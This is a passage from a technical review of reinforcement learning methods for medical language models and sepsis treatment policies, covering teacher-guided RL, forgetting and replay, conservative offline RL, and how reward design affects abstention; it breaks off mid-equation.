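RL alone did well on open answers but fell far behind on Medbullets, where adding teacher answers raised scores by about 14 to 16 points. This fits the rule of broadening a model's abilities before refining them. OnePO's lead over SFT followed by RL was only 1.8 to 3.4 points. The lead was about the same when the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose answers include its reasoning. Medical accuracy alone is therefore a modest reason to drop the SFT stage.

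### How OnePO uses a teacher's answer

The simplest way to use a teacher in RL is to add its answer to the group of answers that GRPO compares. Chen and colleagues identify two problems with this. In earlier methods of this kind, a token $o_t$ in a good teacher answer with advantage $A$ contributes a gradient proportional to

$$A\,\pi_\theta(o_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

The RL gradient includes a factor $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ that the SFT gradient lacks. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets about a thousandth of the gradient it would get in SFT, even though unlikely tokens often carry new knowledge. The researchers call this gradient starvation. The other problem comes later in training, when the model can already outperform the teacher but training on the teacher's old answers holds it back.

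For each question, OnePO works as follows.

1. The model samples eight answers, and the reward function scores them together with one teacher answer written in advance.
2. If the teacher's score is strictly higher than the best of the eight, the teacher's answer replaces one of them at random. Otherwise the algorithm leaves it out, a step the researchers call teacher retirement.
3. GRPO computes advantages for the group and treats the model's own answers in the usual way.
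4. For tokens in the teacher's answer, the algorithm changes the probability ratio and rescales the gradient.

The changed ratio and the rescaling factor are

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\max\{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_t),\,c\}},\qquad g_t=\frac{c}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples and $c=0.1$ is the probability floor. The factor $g_t$ multiplies the clipped objective and counts as a constant in the gradient. It applies only if the token's old probability is below the floor and the answer's advantage is positive. In all other cases it is 1.

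For a token with a probability of 0.001, ordinary GRPO divides by that probability, so with the upper limit of 0.28 used here, clipping would stop the token's probability from rising past 0.00128. With the floor, it can rise to 0.128. The floor alone would reduce the token's gradient to 1% of its strength in SFT, but the rescaling restores it to full strength. Once the old probability reaches 0.1, neither correction applies and the token follows ordinary GRPO. Early in training, OnePO is therefore close to SFT, but it imitates only answers that are better than the model's own and concentrates on their unlikely tokens.

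With a reward of 0 or 1, the teacher's answer is used only when all eight of the model's answers are wrong and the teacher's is right. In the earlier example of the rare adrenal tumour, this would let the model learn from the 66% of groups that contained no correct diagnosis.

To test whether a model could learn something new, the researchers invented a drug, "AHA-Medicine", and had the teacher call it the most powerful medicine of 2026. The model received a reward of 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1 for recognising that the drug was fictitious. The model trained with RL alone never encountered the name. With SFT followed by RL, the model learned the claim but its reward stayed at 0.5, while with OnePO it learned the claim and then reached a reward of 1. The average probability of the name's tokens rose from about 0.001 to 0.99 within eight training steps with OnePO, but hardly changed without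 the rescaling.

The same experiment suggests that OnePO can be combined with a KL penalty. With weak penalties in both the loss and the reward, the model needed eight steps to learn the claim instead of seven, and it stayed closer to its reference. But learning this fast is also risky, because the model could learn a wrong dose from a teacher's answer just as quickly if the reward didn't penalize the error.

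Using teacher answers poorly was worse than using none. On HealthBench, OnePO scored 65.4 and RL without a teacher scored 59.8. OnePO's score dropped to 57.3 without the rescaling, 52.7 when teacher answers were kept throughout training, and 49.1 without the floor. The last run also lacked the rescaling, because setting $c$ to zero switches off both. The teacher's quality mattered less. The model scored 67.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and 66.0 with the much weaker Qwen3-8B.

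*TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the method adds a term for imitating an expert's solution, and the weight of this term falls to zero during training. Looser triggers, which used the expert's solutions more often, gave worse results. In a simulated household, the agent completed 80.9% of tasks with the falling weight and 63.5% when the weight stayed at 1.

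### What each route preserved

Chen and colleagues also tested two general abilities. They used IFEval to check whether a model follows explicit instructions, for example about format or length, and GSM8K to test whether it can solve school mathematics problems.

| Training | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 55.3 | 91.8 |
| SFT then RL | 48.8 | 89.7 |
| RL alone | 37.7 | 87.8 |
| OnePO | 54.2 | 92.3 |

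The researchers do not give the starting model's scores, so the table compares the routes but doesn't measure forgetting from the start. For example, the low IFEval score after RL alone may not reflect forgetting, because the starting model was a base model and may never have learned to follow instructions well.

In the table's only comparison of a model before and after RL, adding RL after SFT lowered the IFEval score by 6.5 points and the GSM8K score by 2.1. The IFEval percentages are consistent with a test of 541 prompts, which would make the loss about 35 prompts. RL therefore seems to have damaged a skill the model had after SFT. OnePO scored only about six prompts below SFT alone on IFEval.

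It isn't clear why OnePO did better. Training in one stage may have avoided a damaging shift between objectives, as the researchers suggest. Or the model may have kept seeing examples of how to follow instructions, in the teacher's answers, during RL. Adding the same selected teacher answers to the RL stage after SFT could help separate these explanations.

Starting scores on at least the medical tests are available for the larger HuatuoGPT-3 models, which have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained these models on 70,000 tasks, including 10,000 from outside medicine.

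| | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 28.6 | 38.7 | 40.8 | 48.1 |
| Medbullets | 77.0 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 81.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |

These gains suggest that a long RL run without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily erode medical knowledge. But 30,000 of the training tasks were multiple-choice medical questions, so the tests are similar to the tasks the model was rewarded on. They also don't measure whether the model still recognises when a case lacks information.

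### Combining verifiable and rubric rewards

Part of HuatuoGPT-3's breadth comes from training on rewards for exam questions and open tasks at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested this by running OnePO on the smaller model with each kind of task alone and with both together.

| Reward | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro (medical) | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 11.7 |
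| Verifiable only | 24.2 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubric only | 63.7 | 44.8 | 67.0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 24.9 |

Each reward mainly improved what it measured. Training on exam questions more than doubled the Medbullets score but raised HealthBench by only 2 points. Training on open tasks nearly tripled the HealthBench score but barely changed the MedXpertQA score. Combining the rewards matched or nearly matched the better single reward on every test. The combined run used twice as many tasks as either single-reward run, though, so its small gains on HealthBench may come from the extra data.

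No score fell below the starting model's, so the table shows that some rewards did not develop certain abilities, not that the model forgot them. The starting scores were also low, which left little room for them to fall. Even so, developers who want a model to keep a habit, such as asking for a missing test, can use this result as a reason to add tasks whose reward depends on that habit, rather than rely on exam questions to preserve it.

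This only helps if the rubrics are right. GPT-5 Chat wrote them, automatic checks removed 11.6% of the points, and a senior medical student rejected 4 of 130 that remained. The small grader used during training agreed only moderately well with a doctor's judgements (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62). The prompt for writing rubrics included a sample rubric on a tropical skin infection that deducts 8 points for saying that confirming the diagnosis is crucial, which is probably a sign error. The same error in a training rubric would teach a model to stop giving this safe advice.

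### Whether RL repairs what SFT removed

Most developers will continue to use SFT first, so it matters whether the RL stage can undo the damage SFT does. The most direct medical evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), in which Wei, Lin and colleagues trained three small language models to list which of 13 findings a chest X-ray report mentions and to explain the list. They first used SFT on 2,000 reports labeled by GPT-4o, then GRPO on the same reports.

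The SFT targets had a reasoning field, but the researchers left it empty. In the GRPO stage, 80% of the reward depended on the accuracy of the list and 20% on the format. The format score was zero if the reasoning was missing or just repeated the list. Their main measure, reasoning recall, is the share of the true findings that the reasoning mentions. The results are for 100 reports labelled by a radiologist and another expert.

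| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 45.6% | 72.5% |
| Phi-3 | 40.0% | 71.5% | 71.4% |

By this measure, LLaMA ended at nearly four times its original score, although Wei and colleagues describe its loss as catastrophic forgetting and its recovery as partial. The other two models lost no recall during SFT, but Qwen's reasoning covered a smaller share of the findings it listed.

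SFT had trained LLaMA to leave the reasoning field blank, but the model had probably not lost the ability to reason. Some of the answers sampled during GRPO must have contained reasoning, because otherwise they would all have received the same format score and the format reward would have had no effect. The reward made the model use that ability again.

Two radiologists compared reasoning from before and after GRPO on 50 reports, without knowing which was which. One preferred the GRPO version in 30 cases and the SFT version in 17, with no preference in 3. The other preferred GRPO in 18 and SFT in 11, with no preference in 21. Both preferred GRPO more often, but neither result alone rules out chance. Where both had a preference, they agreed in 20 of 29 cases. The recall figures are also a weak guide to quality, because a finding can appear in the reasoning without a sound argument for it.

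The researchers also tried replacing GRPO with further SFT on 200 reports that included reasoning from GPT-4o. Recall was higher than with GRPO in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but GRPO gave more accurate lists of findings in five of the nine. A developer with even a few good examples of a lost behavior may be able to restore it without RL.

Fu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that RL can recover only part of what an SFT stage destroys. In their experiments, which were not medical, they trained an agent by GRPO on either household tasks or online shopping, then trained it on the other. The table gives its success rate on the first task. DAPO is the GRPO variant mentioned earlier.

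| Training on the new task | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the new task) | 74.4 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 69.3 | 29.4 |
| SFT then GRPO | 70.3 | 58.7 |
| GRPO alone | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT then DAPO | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| DAPO alone | 72.1 | 62.5 |

Agents trained with SFT and then GRPO scored 4 to 6 points lower on the old task than agents trained with GRPO alone. But in the shopping experiment, GRPO restored 29 of the 35 points lost during SFT. With DAPO, agents that had gone through SFT ended slightly ahead of those that hadn't. Recovery is therefore often incomplete, but the evidence doesn't show that it has to be.

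The difference between the two studies probably comes from the reward. In the radiology study, RL rewarded the behaviour that SFT had suppressed. In the agent experiments, it rewarded only the new task, and the old skill came back as a side effect. Two medical results fit this explanation. RL on images recovered less than a third of what MedVLThinker lost during SFT, and the RL stage in the HuatuoGPT-3 comparison made instruction following worse. Developers can use RL to restore a lost behaviour they know to reward, but other lost behaviours may not return.

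### Replay in RL and in medical training

Replay keeps old material in the training objective, so the objective penalizes updates that make the model worse on that material. If each update in the two-weight model used earlier counts the new and old questions equally, the correct old answer has a probability of 0.92 when the new answer reaches 0.95, compared with 0.38 without replay. The weights are then about −5.4 and 2.4. The old answer's probability dips to about 0.78 during training, so a test halfway through would show a drop that later disappears.

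The best-known use of replay in RL for language models is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They noticed that RL lowered scores on public tests such as reading comprehension and translation, and added a pretraining term to the objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

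The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The second raises the probability of text $z$ from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Each update combines an RL gradient with a pretraining gradient. Adding the pretraining gradient reduced the performance losses on the public tests, and a stronger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute. The comparison supports the argument that a penalty computed on new questions can't fully protect abilities those questions don't use.

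The medical evidence on replay comes from training without RL. Several teams mixed general text into continued pretraining. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared its models with two earlier model families.

| Model | Medical to general text | General test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA | 4:1 | Improved | Improved |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 19:1 | Declined | Declined |
| Meditron | 99:1 | Declined | Improved |

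Xie and colleagues conclude that general text helps prevent forgetting. The proportion of general text can't be the whole explanation, though, since Meditron used the least and still improved on medicine, while PMC-LLaMA did not. The model families also differed in their medical data and training. A later paper on the same models, also titled *Me-LLaMA*, gives the ratio of biomedical papers to clinical notes to general text as 15:1:4. The general text came from a public reconstruction of the starting model's pretraining data. *DxDirector*, a model for managing the whole diagnostic process, also uses replay in continued pretraining to keep general knowledge.

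Replay is harder when the developer of the starting model has not released its instruction data. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the model to generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, which the model continued with a plausible user request, and collected 100,000 requests this way. Three language models each wrote three answers to every request, then scored all nine. The researchers kept the answer with the highest average score.

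They then fine-tuned the model by SFT on a mix of 83% reconstructed general data and 17% medical questions and answers. Its average on four general tests was 39.00 before training and 39.21 afterwards. When they used public instruction datasets for the general part, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81. The difference was largest in advanced mathematics, where the score fell from 23.34 to 23.29 with reconstructed data and to 15.41 with the worst public dataset. Replay material that differs too much from the original training data can therefore itself lower general performance.

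Ding and Wang report no medical scores in this experiment, so the model may have kept its general abilities partly because it learned little medicine. They also include no run on the medical data alone, which would show how much forgetting there was to prevent.

### From diagnosis to prognosis

The most convincing medical test of replay comes from image models that learn a second task about the same disease. In *Robust disease prognosis via diagnostic knowledge preservation*, Rajamohan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning to train models first to grade knee arthritis, Alzheimer's disease and mammograms, and then to predict which patients would get worse or develop cancer.

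With replay, each training batch came from either the new prognosis data or the original diagnosis data, with equal probability. Without replay, the model trained only on patients from the prognosis data, though that data still included their diagnoses. The table gives balanced accuracy on diagnosis, which averages the accuracy for each grade so that rare grades count as much as common ones.

| | Diagnosis training only | Prognosis added, no replay | Prognosis added, with replay |
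|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | 75.1% | 56.6% | 75.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 56.3% | 38.1% | 53.0% |
| Mammograms | 50.9% | 45.2% | 50.4% |

Replay had almost no effect on performance on the new task. Prognosis scores with and without it differed by at most 0.003 for all three diseases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained on both mammogram tasks together from the beginning, balanced accuracy on diagnosis was only 41.3%.

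The models trained without replay mostly forgot particular grades. They could no longer reliably recognise the most severe knee arthritis or established Alzheimer's disease. The prognosis data left out these patients because their disease had already reached the stage the model was supposed to predict. In mammography, the forgotten grade was BI-RADS 0, which means the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging. A model that stops using this grade can no longer flag insufficient evidence, and because the grade is rare, overall accuracy might barely change.

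This experiment tests closely related tasks, where the risk of interference is highest, unlike the experiments that followed medical training with mazes or mathematics. It doesn't show how replay would work with RL. But the forgetting occurred because the new training set lacked certain kinds of patient, which could happen just as easily in RL. Developers could therefore compare the cases in the new training set with those in the old one and replay the kinds that are missing.

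### When developers can't keep the patient data

Rajamohan and colleagues could replay real scans because they had de-identified research data, collected with patients' consent or under an ethics board's waiver. They acknowledge that the original data may be unavailable when one institution shares a model with another. Privacy law can also limit replay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally limits how long an organisation may keep identifiable data, with exceptions for research, and the US health privacy law HIPAA restricts the use and sharing of identifiable records.

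Privacy also limits how developers can produce substitutes. Xie and colleagues compared their models with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on only 8 of 12 datasets because the other four contained patient information that they could not send to an outside company. The same restriction would prevent a hospital from having outside models answer questions based on its records, as Ding and Wang did with general requests. Synthetic data is not automatically anonymous either, because a model trained on patient records may repeat parts of them when it generates replay material.

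Distillation from the starting model avoids storing old answers or records. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and a set of questions $Q$ about abilities worth protecting, which doctors can write without using real patients. During RL, the current model answers these questions. The frozen copy reads each answer and gives its own probabilities for every next token, and training moves the current model towards them:

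$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Because the current model writes the answers, training corrects it in the situations its own output now creates. SFT on stored answers from the starting model lacks this advantage, which may be why it caused heavy forgetting in the experiments on on-policy data. Stored answers can still work in some settings. In Ding and Wang's simplest version, Llama wrote the requests and one answer to each, and its general average fell only from 39.00 to 38.81.

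Unlike the GRPO penalty, distillation uses earlier questions and compares whole distributions instead of sampled answers. This matters for habits that have become too rare to appear in most groups of samples, because the GRPO penalty has little effect on a habit in groups where it doesn't appear. Suppose the starting model asked for a missing test half the time and the current model does so 1% of the time. If the choice depends on one token, distillation compares the two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.01, every time the model reaches that point. The gradient on the request's logit then has a size of 0.49. It would be only 0.05 if the order of the two models in the divergence were reversed.

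Distillation preserves the starting model's faults, such as an outdated dose or a tendency to guess, along with its strengths. If SFT has already removed a habit, a copy taken after SFT can't bring it back. The questions must also cover the behaviour to be preserved, which for abstention means including cases that lack the facts needed to answer. How well distillation would protect a clinical model during RL is still unknown.

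## Conservative training of treatment policies from patient records

Treatment policies choose doses or other interventions. A language model can safely try eight answers to an exam question, but a treatment policy that tried out doses could kill patients, so developers usually can't let it learn by trial and error. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* explains that, for safety and ethical reasons, such policies often learn from a fixed set of past records, which is called offline RL.

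Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common test case. Patients often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Researchers often divide the doses of each into five levels, giving 25 combinations, and have the policy choose one every few hours. In the simplest design, the policy receives a reward only at the end, +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not.

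The policy relies on a value estimate $Q(s,a)$, the reward to expect if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ and the policy makes all later decisions. Standard Q-learning moves each estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the patient's next recorded state, and $\gamma$, often 0.99, discounts later rewards. Repeated updates carry the final outcome back to earlier decisions.

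### A dose recorded three times

Suppose the records contain 503 similar patients facing their last treatment decision, with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death. Doctors gave dose A to 500 of them, and 400 survived, for an average reward of 0.6. They gave dose B to the other three, who all survived, for an average of 1. A policy that picks the dose with the higher average would give everyone dose B. But if the true survival rate on dose B were only 60%, its expected reward would be 0.2, and all three patients would still survive 22% of the time.

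*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the error for dose B can be about 13 times as large as for dose A. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favours the dose whose results look best by chance. If ten rare doses are each given to three patients and each has a true survival rate of 60%, there is a 91% chance that all three patients survive on at least one dose. The target then passes the inflated value back to earlier decisions.

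A neural network also extrapolates from the doses in the records to estimate the value of doses that no patient received, and these estimates can be wrong. In ordinary RL, the policy would try such a dose and the outcome would correct the estimate, but offline RL cannot try new doses.

### Lowering the value of rare actions

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual fitting error. A common version minimises

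$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the clinicians' policy, estimated from the records, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm pushes down the values of all actions, especially the highest ones. The next term pushes up the values of actions that clinicians chose. For a single decision with average recorded reward $\bar r(a)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

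$$Q(a)=\bar r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right),\qquad p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

The reduction is large when $\mu(a)$ is small, as it is for dose B.

| $\alpha$ | Value of dose A | Value of dose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | −2.40 |

Even the weak penalty makes dose A the better choice. The strong one pushes dose B below −1, the value of the worst possible outcome. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a simpler penalty, which only pushes values down, tends to underestimate them too much. The term Kumar and colleagues add for recorded actions reduces this problem, but the example shows that a rare dose can still get a value that is far too low.

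Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated average value is very likely to be no higher than its true value. This version of the guarantee doesn't cover each dose separately, and the estimate for dose A ends slightly too high at 0.62. The guarantee accounts for chance error but not for bias in the records. If doctors gave dose B mainly to patients who looked healthier at the bedside, and the records didn't show this, the estimate for dose B would be too high even with thousands of records.

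Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of treatments that clinicians rarely chose in the patient records. This doesn't necessarily make dosing more cautious, because if clinicians usually give a high dose, CQL lowers the value of a low one. CQL also lets every network weight change freely, so it doesn't protect earlier knowledge as elastic weight consolidation does.

### Staying near clinicians' choices

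Developers can also leave the values alone and penalise the policy for departing from what clinicians did. In each state, the policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

This penalty has the same form as the KL penalty for language models, but the clinicians' policy replaces the starting model. The best policy is again proportional to $\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. With the uncorrected values of 0.6 and 1, this policy gives dose B a probability of 0.9% at $\lambda=1$, 25% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 95% at $\lambda=0.05$. A small coefficient gives little protection because the penalty doesn't correct the inflated value.

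### Early collapse when reward training begins

Some developers train a policy to imitate experts, then train it to maximize a reward. In *A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning*, a network learns to copy machine settings from reference radiotherapy plans before RL, which discourages it from exploring obviously bad settings later. But a policy trained on expert choices or old records can collapse in performance soon after it begins learning from new experience.

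One cause of forgetting is badly scaled value estimates. Suppose the policy's preferred dose has a true value of 0.6, but conservative training has set its estimated value to −0.8. During further training in a simulator, the policy tries a worse dose and receives a reward of 0.1. Because 0.1 is higher than −0.8, training shifts the policy towards the worse dose until the estimates recover.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this pattern in a simulated robot that had to pick up and place objects. Its success rate fell when fine-tuning began and recovered as the values rose to a realistic scale. They changed the part of the CQL penalty that pushes values down, replacing $Q(s,a)$ with

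$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the average return of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. The penalty now stops lowering a value once it falls below that average. If clinicians average 0.5 in the example, the preferred dose stays near or above 0.5, and a result of 0.1 no longer looks like an improvement. The method outperformed earlier ones on 9 of 11 robot and navigation tasks.

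Starting again with a new value function can cause a similar problem. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a value function trained from scratch often disrupts the policy early on, so its method trains the new function before fine-tuning the policy.

Policies can also forget how to act in situations they no longer encounter. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied this in the dungeon game NetHack in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). They started with a policy trained to imitate 115 billion steps of play by an expert program. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. As ordinary RL trained it mostly on that level, it lost skills it needed later in the game, and its overall score fell.

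They added a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The states $s$ can come from the current policy's play or from stored pretraining data, in which case the penalty is a form of replay. With states from current play, the NetHack score rose above 10,000. The same version failed on a four-stage robot task. The starting policy knew only the last two stages, and the version failed because it also made the policy being trained copy the starting policy's bad behaviour in the first two. With stored states from the last two stages, the robot completed the whole sequence 80% of the time.

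Similarly, if a sepsis policy's RL training in a simulator covers mostly the first hours of shock, the policy could forget what it learned from clinicians about reducing vasopressors days later. A penalty computed on stored records from those later days might prevent this, but Wołczyk and colleagues tested such penalties only on games and robots.

Continued imitation can do harm when the old records are no longer available. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that keeps imitating without them learns from the agent's own narrow recent experience, which quickly erases the original behaviour. Freezing the pretrained imitation model substantially improved results with three RL methods.

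### A sepsis policy built on imitation

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoid the collapse by never using rewards to update their imitation model. They trained this model, a language model with 4 billion weights, to predict clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. A separate network learned to estimate the value of treatments from the outcomes of 4,043 patients in MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. At each decision, the language model proposes eight treatments, and the system picks the one with the highest estimated value, preferring treatments on which two sets of value estimates roughly agree.

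Choosing only among the imitation model's proposals limits how far the policy can depart from clinicians' habits. With $N$ proposals, the policy's KL divergence from the imitation model is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.2 for eight proposals. If the imitation model proposed dose B in 0.6% of cases, as often as clinicians gave it, a system with eight proposals would choose it at most 4.7% of the time, however high its estimated value.

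The researchers estimated how 500 other patients would have fared under each policy. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a model on the records to predict a policy's value. The doubly robust estimate corrects those predictions using recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment the policy would probably have chosen. Survival counts as +1 and death as −1, both discounted over time.

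| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 |
| Values without imitation | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Imitation alone | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| Imitation, then selection by value | 0.881 | 0.685 |

The combined policy outperformed clinicians by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300) according to the doubly robust estimate. At a second hospital, with 571 patients and locally retrained value networks, the difference was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172), so it could be due to chance.

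The estimates are unreliable. The policy without imitation scores above clinicians under FQE but far below them under the doubly robust estimate. The score for random treatment is below −1, the lowest average any policy can have. Errors grow over a stay because each decision multiplies the patient's weight by a ratio, the policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment divided by the clinicians' probability. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 at every decision, the weight reaches 58 after ten decisions. Pei and colleagues capped the ratio at each step, and nearly half the ratios for the combined policy reached the cap.

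The size of the gain is also hard to believe. If stays still averaged about ten decisions, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 98% of patients survived, compared with 85% in the records. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality.

### Other evidence from sepsis records

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CQL to choose daily steroid doses. They developed the policy with records from 3,070 patients and tested it on 372 from another database. The policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day, it recommended them for 22% of patients in the second group, while clinicians gave them to 47%. The policy's value, estimated by FQE, was 1.94 in the first database and 1.82 in the second, compared with 1.84 and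 1.71 for clinicians.

These values can't be right under the rewards the paper describes. In the first database, 38.6% of patients died, so the average final reward is 0.23. Rewards for better organ function and blood sugar add at most 0.15 a day over seven days, so the clinicians' average total reward couldn't exceed about 1.3. The claimed advantage of 0.10 is smaller than the unexplained gap between this limit and the reported values. It was also estimated only with FQE, the method that favoured the policy without imitation in Pei and colleagues' comparison.

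In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 3,608 patients to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, while clinicians had given it to 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the policy's recommendation. This association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour ones, or weighted all parts of the reward equally. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because randomised trials of such drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

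A treatment policy can also perform well on average but poorly in difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. In an experiment on six such decisions, physicians who saw the recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendations.

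### Errors that conservative methods preserve

Staying close to clinicians' choices also preserves their mistakes. *Smart Imitator*, a paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, warns that strict imitation can perpetuate errors. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise note that their penalties can do harm by stopping a poor starting policy from improving.

The other protections have the same weakness. If doctors usually start a drug too late, the records contain few examples of earlier use. CQL then lowers the value of starting early, a KL penalty discourages it, and an imitation model rarely selects it. In the two-dose example, even if dose B saved 95% of patients, the records could show the same three survivors, and CQL would then give dose B the same low value.

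Resolving such cases requires new evidence. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The trial randomises hospitals to alternating periods of recommending vasopressin either early or only once the dose of other vasopressors reaches four times the early threshold, and compares deaths within 28 days.

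## Whether safety behaviour survives, and how to test it

A clinical model can keep its exam scores while its safety behaviour gets worse. Five kinds of behaviour matter most to patients, and a model can err in either direction on each.

| Behaviour | Too little of it | Too much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when facts are missing | Gives a dose without knowing the patient's kidney function | Withholds a decision that the missing fact couldn't change |
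| Noticing red flags | Treats a sudden, severe headache as migraine | Orders an urgent scan for every headache |
| Sending emergencies to care | Advises rest for a heart attack | Sends minor complaints to hospital |
| Respecting contraindications | Recommends a drug to a patient who is allergic to it | Withholds a useful drug because of a trivial interaction |
| Refusing harmful requests | Helps falsify a medical record | Refuses a legitimate question about overdoses |

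RL puts more pressure on some of these behaviours than on others. A reward for correct answers discourages abstention, because a model can't earn it by declining to answer. The same reward puts little pressure on refusals to falsify a record, because the training questions rarely include such requests. Most of the evidence fits this difference. Abstention often collapses under ordinary RL, while refusals of harmful requests mostly survive.

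### Why guessing pays

The simplest verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. A blind guess among four options therefore earns 0.25 more on average than saying that a test result is missing. GRPO trains the model on that difference, as in the spironolactone example, where the request for blood results got the same negative advantage as a wrong answer.

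Developers can change the calculation by charging for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, then answering earns

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

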